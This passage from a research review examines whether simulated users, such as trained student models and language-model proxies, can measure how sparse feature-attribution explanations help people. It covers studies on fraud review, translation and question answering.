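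This makes SimEvals a poor test of sparsity. Truncating a list can't add information, because anyone with the full list could drop the smaller weights to get the short one. Given enough training examples, a flexible proxy should do at least as well with the full list. It can do better with a truncated list only if it has too few examples to learn which weights to ignore. Refitting is a partial exception, since the recomputed weights may contain information that the full list lacks, but the proxy's score still doesn't reflect that a shorter list gives people less to read.

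### Six weights out of 112

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried SimEvals on a real job, reviewing online purchases for fraud. Professional analysts at a fraud-detection company had done these reviews in an earlier study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. The analysts saw each purchase's 112 features, a model's fraud score and, in some conditions, an explanation listing the six features with the largest weights.

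The analysts had to decide whether a purchase was fraudulent, so this was a decision task rather than forward simulation. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost, so lower figures are better:

| Shown with the purchase | Lost by proxy | Lost by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
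| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP are attribution methods for models built from decision trees. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone for either the proxies or the analysts. Martin and colleagues count this as agreement, but two inconclusive results can easily agree by chance. Each proxy was tested on only 500 purchases, and the 90 percent interval for the proxy given only the score ran from 4.7 to 12.7 percent. The purchases also differed between explanations. The fraud model itself lost 16.4 percent on LIME's purchases and 10.2 percent on TreeInterpreter's, so LIME may have looked worse partly because its cases were harder.

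The researchers also checked whether the proxies could predict what the analysts decided about each purchase. They used a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The proxies scored between 0.68 and 0.73, and the fraud model's own score predicted the decisions about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73. The researchers therefore learned little from the proxies about individual decisions that they couldn't have learned from the fraud model.

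In another simulation, Martin and colleagues withheld the purchase and gave the proxy only the fraud score and the six weights. Its losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2 percent instead of 7.1) and rose slightly with TreeSHAP (9.7 instead of 8.1). With LIME, losses rose significantly, from 10.3 to 15.2 percent, possibly because LIME tended to list the same feature for many purchases. The researchers suggest analysts could save time by looking only at the score and a short explanation.

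The simulation suggests how much information such a display would lose, but not how much time it would save or whether analysts would make better decisions. The three analysts the researchers interviewed considered all the features of legitimate purchases similarly important, so a six-feature display might seem incomplete to them. Martin and colleagues also expect people and proxies to differ because analysts don't have time to examine every piece of information as a model would. This lack of time is presumably much of the reason for showing only six weights.

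### Students that learn from attributions

A simulated user that sees the explanation during the test can succeed by copying the answer from it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoid this by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student sees explanations of the teacher's outputs during training but not during the test, much like the people in Arora and colleagues' study of hotel reviews. They measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves the student's ability to predict the teacher's output on new texts.

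Attention was the most useful method tested in *Evaluating Explanations*. It reports the internal weights a neural network uses when it combines information from different words. However, the student models that learned best took in explanations through their own attention, so attention weights may help these students more than they would help a person.

A recent study of machine translation shows how much the student's design can matter. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used eight methods to score how much each word of a sentence affected each word of its translation. They fed these scores into a student's attention and measured how closely the student's translations matched human ones using BLEU, a 0-to-100 scale based on shared words and phrases.

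For German to English, the student scored 25.8 without attributions. When the researchers inserted attributions into the part of the student that processes the German sentence, it scored 45.8 with attention scores from the smaller of two teachers and 29.1 with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. When they inserted the same attention scores into the part that links the German to the English, the student scored 25.6, slightly worse than without attributions. The attention scores were the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference came entirely from how the student used them.

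Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' students, this student model also received the attributions during the test. The researchers had computed them from the translation the student was supposed to produce, so the scores could leak parts of the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an idealized setting and use the results only to rank methods.

The researchers also trained another network to reproduce the attribution scores. Students did better with methods whose three highest-scoring words this network could reproduce accurately. A few high scores may therefore contain much of the useful information, but the researchers didn't test this by giving students only three words. Such a test also wouldn't measure any benefit of having fewer scores to read, because a student processes every word's score at once.

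### Language models as readers

A language model needs no special training to read an explanation written in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, used a language model to test feature attributions for three models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method found the sentences or words that most affected each answer, and a template turned them into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences.

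The proxy user was GPT-5-mini. It saw a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and it had to predict the model's answer to the second question. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly, averaged over the three models:

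| Shown in the explanation | Top one | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | +13.8 | +14.2 | +16.9 |
| Sentences and words from them | +8.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 |
| Words | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

This result favors longer explanations, at least those made of sentences, mainly for one model. Most of the gain from the second and third sentences came from Mistral, for which the improvement grew from 9.9 to 16.4 points. For the other two models, it grew by less than 2 points, and two sentences were worse than one.

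The size of each item mattered more than the number of items. A one-sentence explanation and a one-word explanation each have a single non-zero weight, so they are equally sparse by the usual count, but the word was much less useful, as one example illustrates. The model answered "Arthur Woolf" when asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805. The most important word was "Arthur", which was already in the answer given to the proxy. The most important sentence also said that Woolf was a British engineer and had invented a way to reduce heat loss a year earlier.

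Extra text can affect a language model, even though it may not tire of reading three sentences as a person might. Adding a word to the top sentence cut the gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points, although the sentence already contained that word. Sparsity could therefore matter for language models too, but for different reasons than for people. The effect also depends on the language model, since adding the word made no difference when DeepSeek-R1 was the proxy for one of the three models.

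It's also unclear how much the proxy learned about the model from the sentences. The published prompts didn't include the Wikipedia passage, so a quoted sentence gave GPT-5-mini part of the text it needed to answer the second question itself. Hong and Roth tested this for the Llama model with randomly chosen sentences, which added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution method chose. The choice of sentence clearly mattered, but the method's chosen sentences might have contained more relevant facts.

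Two other results in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* support this suspicion. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped the proxy more than any attribution did, but Mistral's reasoning improved the proxy's predictions of the other two models slightly more than its predictions of Mistral. The proxy must have been learning largely about the passage, since it wasn't learning anything specific to the model it had to predict. The researchers also trained students that did have the passage, and learning from attributions changed these students' accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points.

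The size of the benefit also varied a lot between proxies. With DeepSeek-R1, the top sentence added 3.9 points for Llama, instead of 16.9. The two proxies made exactly the same prediction in only 29 percent of these cases.

None of these comparisons involved people, but an earlier experiment by the same researchers did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked language models and 28 people to predict another model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations they saw were that model's own written justifications, not feature attributions. These raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, but by only 2 for people, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. People's average confidence still rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

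The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The proxies could decline to guess, which apparently counted as a mistake, so explanations may have helped partly by making them answer more often. But on individual predictions, the proxy gave the same yes or no as people only about 60 percent of the time. That is low agreement for questions with two possible answers, and it suggests that a language model's score is weak evidence of how much an explanation will help a person.

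### When the proxy solves the task itself

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which Antonin Poché and colleagues published in September 2026, examined whether language models use the explanations at all. It extended ConSim, a test Poché and others introduced in 2025. In ConSim, a language model reads a description of a classification task and 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts overall.

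The new study used four language models as proxies and six collections of texts, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies. The proxies did surprisingly well with only the task description and the names of the possible labels, matching the classifier more than 70 percent of the time on several collections. Always giving the correct label would score 50 percent, so these proxies must also have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because the same texts were difficult for both.

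Explanations could add little because so much of the answer was available from general knowledge. Attributions significantly improved accuracy for only one of the four proxies, while explanations based on broader concepts usually raised accuracy by one to three points for three of them. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. On average, two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77 to 90 percent of texts, even when one version had explanations and the other had only the label names.

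The IMDB film reviews give the clearest evidence that the proxies were judging sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the label names, all four identified a review's true sentiment more than 90 percent of the time. But whatever the prompt, they matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 percent of reviews, about what they would get by ignoring the classifier and labeling the reviews correctly. Telling a proxy to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally made its predictions worse.

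People take this shortcut too, which is why Baer and colleagues used abstract curves and Nofshin and colleagues used aliens. But language models are trained on so much text that it's harder to find a task their training data doesn't cover.

The test therefore couldn't distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones. Poché and colleagues compared ten attribution methods with one of the proxies. LIME came first, but it led each of the others by at most 0.4 percentage points on average, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. The methods may have been about equally useful, but a proxy whose predictions depend little on the explanations would give the same result even if some methods were much more faithful or much sparser than others.

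ConSim hides the label names to try to block the shortcut. The proxy gets "Class_0" or "Class_1" instead of "surgeon" or "dentist" and has to infer from the examples what each one means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem. They tested a made-up explanation that only named the hidden label, for instance one that linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it improved accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation and by 2.2 points over the best real method in their comparison. When the label names were visible, it made almost no difference.

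The demonstration used concepts, but an attribution could leak a label in the same way. If the explanation of a Class_1 biography highlights "dentistry", the proxy can guess what Class_1 means from that word alone. A one-word explanation could then score as well as a complete one, so sparsity would look harmless no matter how much the explanation left out.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing more examples that the classifier gets wrong, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, comparing several proxies and always including an explanation that only leaks the label. Their own proxies were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason step by step before answering. The best current models might more reliably follow the instruction to imitate a classifier. They would also be better at solving the task themselves, so they might not depend more on explanations.

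### Giving the proxy a limit

None of these proxies had a deliberate limit on effort. They can measure, with varying success, how much an explanation reveals, but an extra weight takes them little or no effort to process, so they will tend to underestimate how much sparsity helps people.

Researchers can build a limit into a proxy, as Nofshin and colleagues did with one that added only the two largest terms, but the limit then helps decide the result. A proxy that can use exactly two weights will do well with a two-weight list whenever two weights are enough. The reader-error model has the same weakness, because the error size researchers choose largely determines which length is best.

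Estimating the limit from people's behavior would be better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues partly did this when they adjusted CoAX's settings to match their participants' answers. But every participant saw five attributes, so the data couldn't show whether people read nine bars as accurately as five.

Researchers could instead measure how people's mistakes increase with the length of the list for one model, set the proxy's limit to match, and test the proxy's predictions on new people and a different model. The second model should use many features, so that shortening the explanation makes it less faithful. If the proxy correctly predicted which length worked best for those people, researchers would have some reason to trust it on untested lengths and models.
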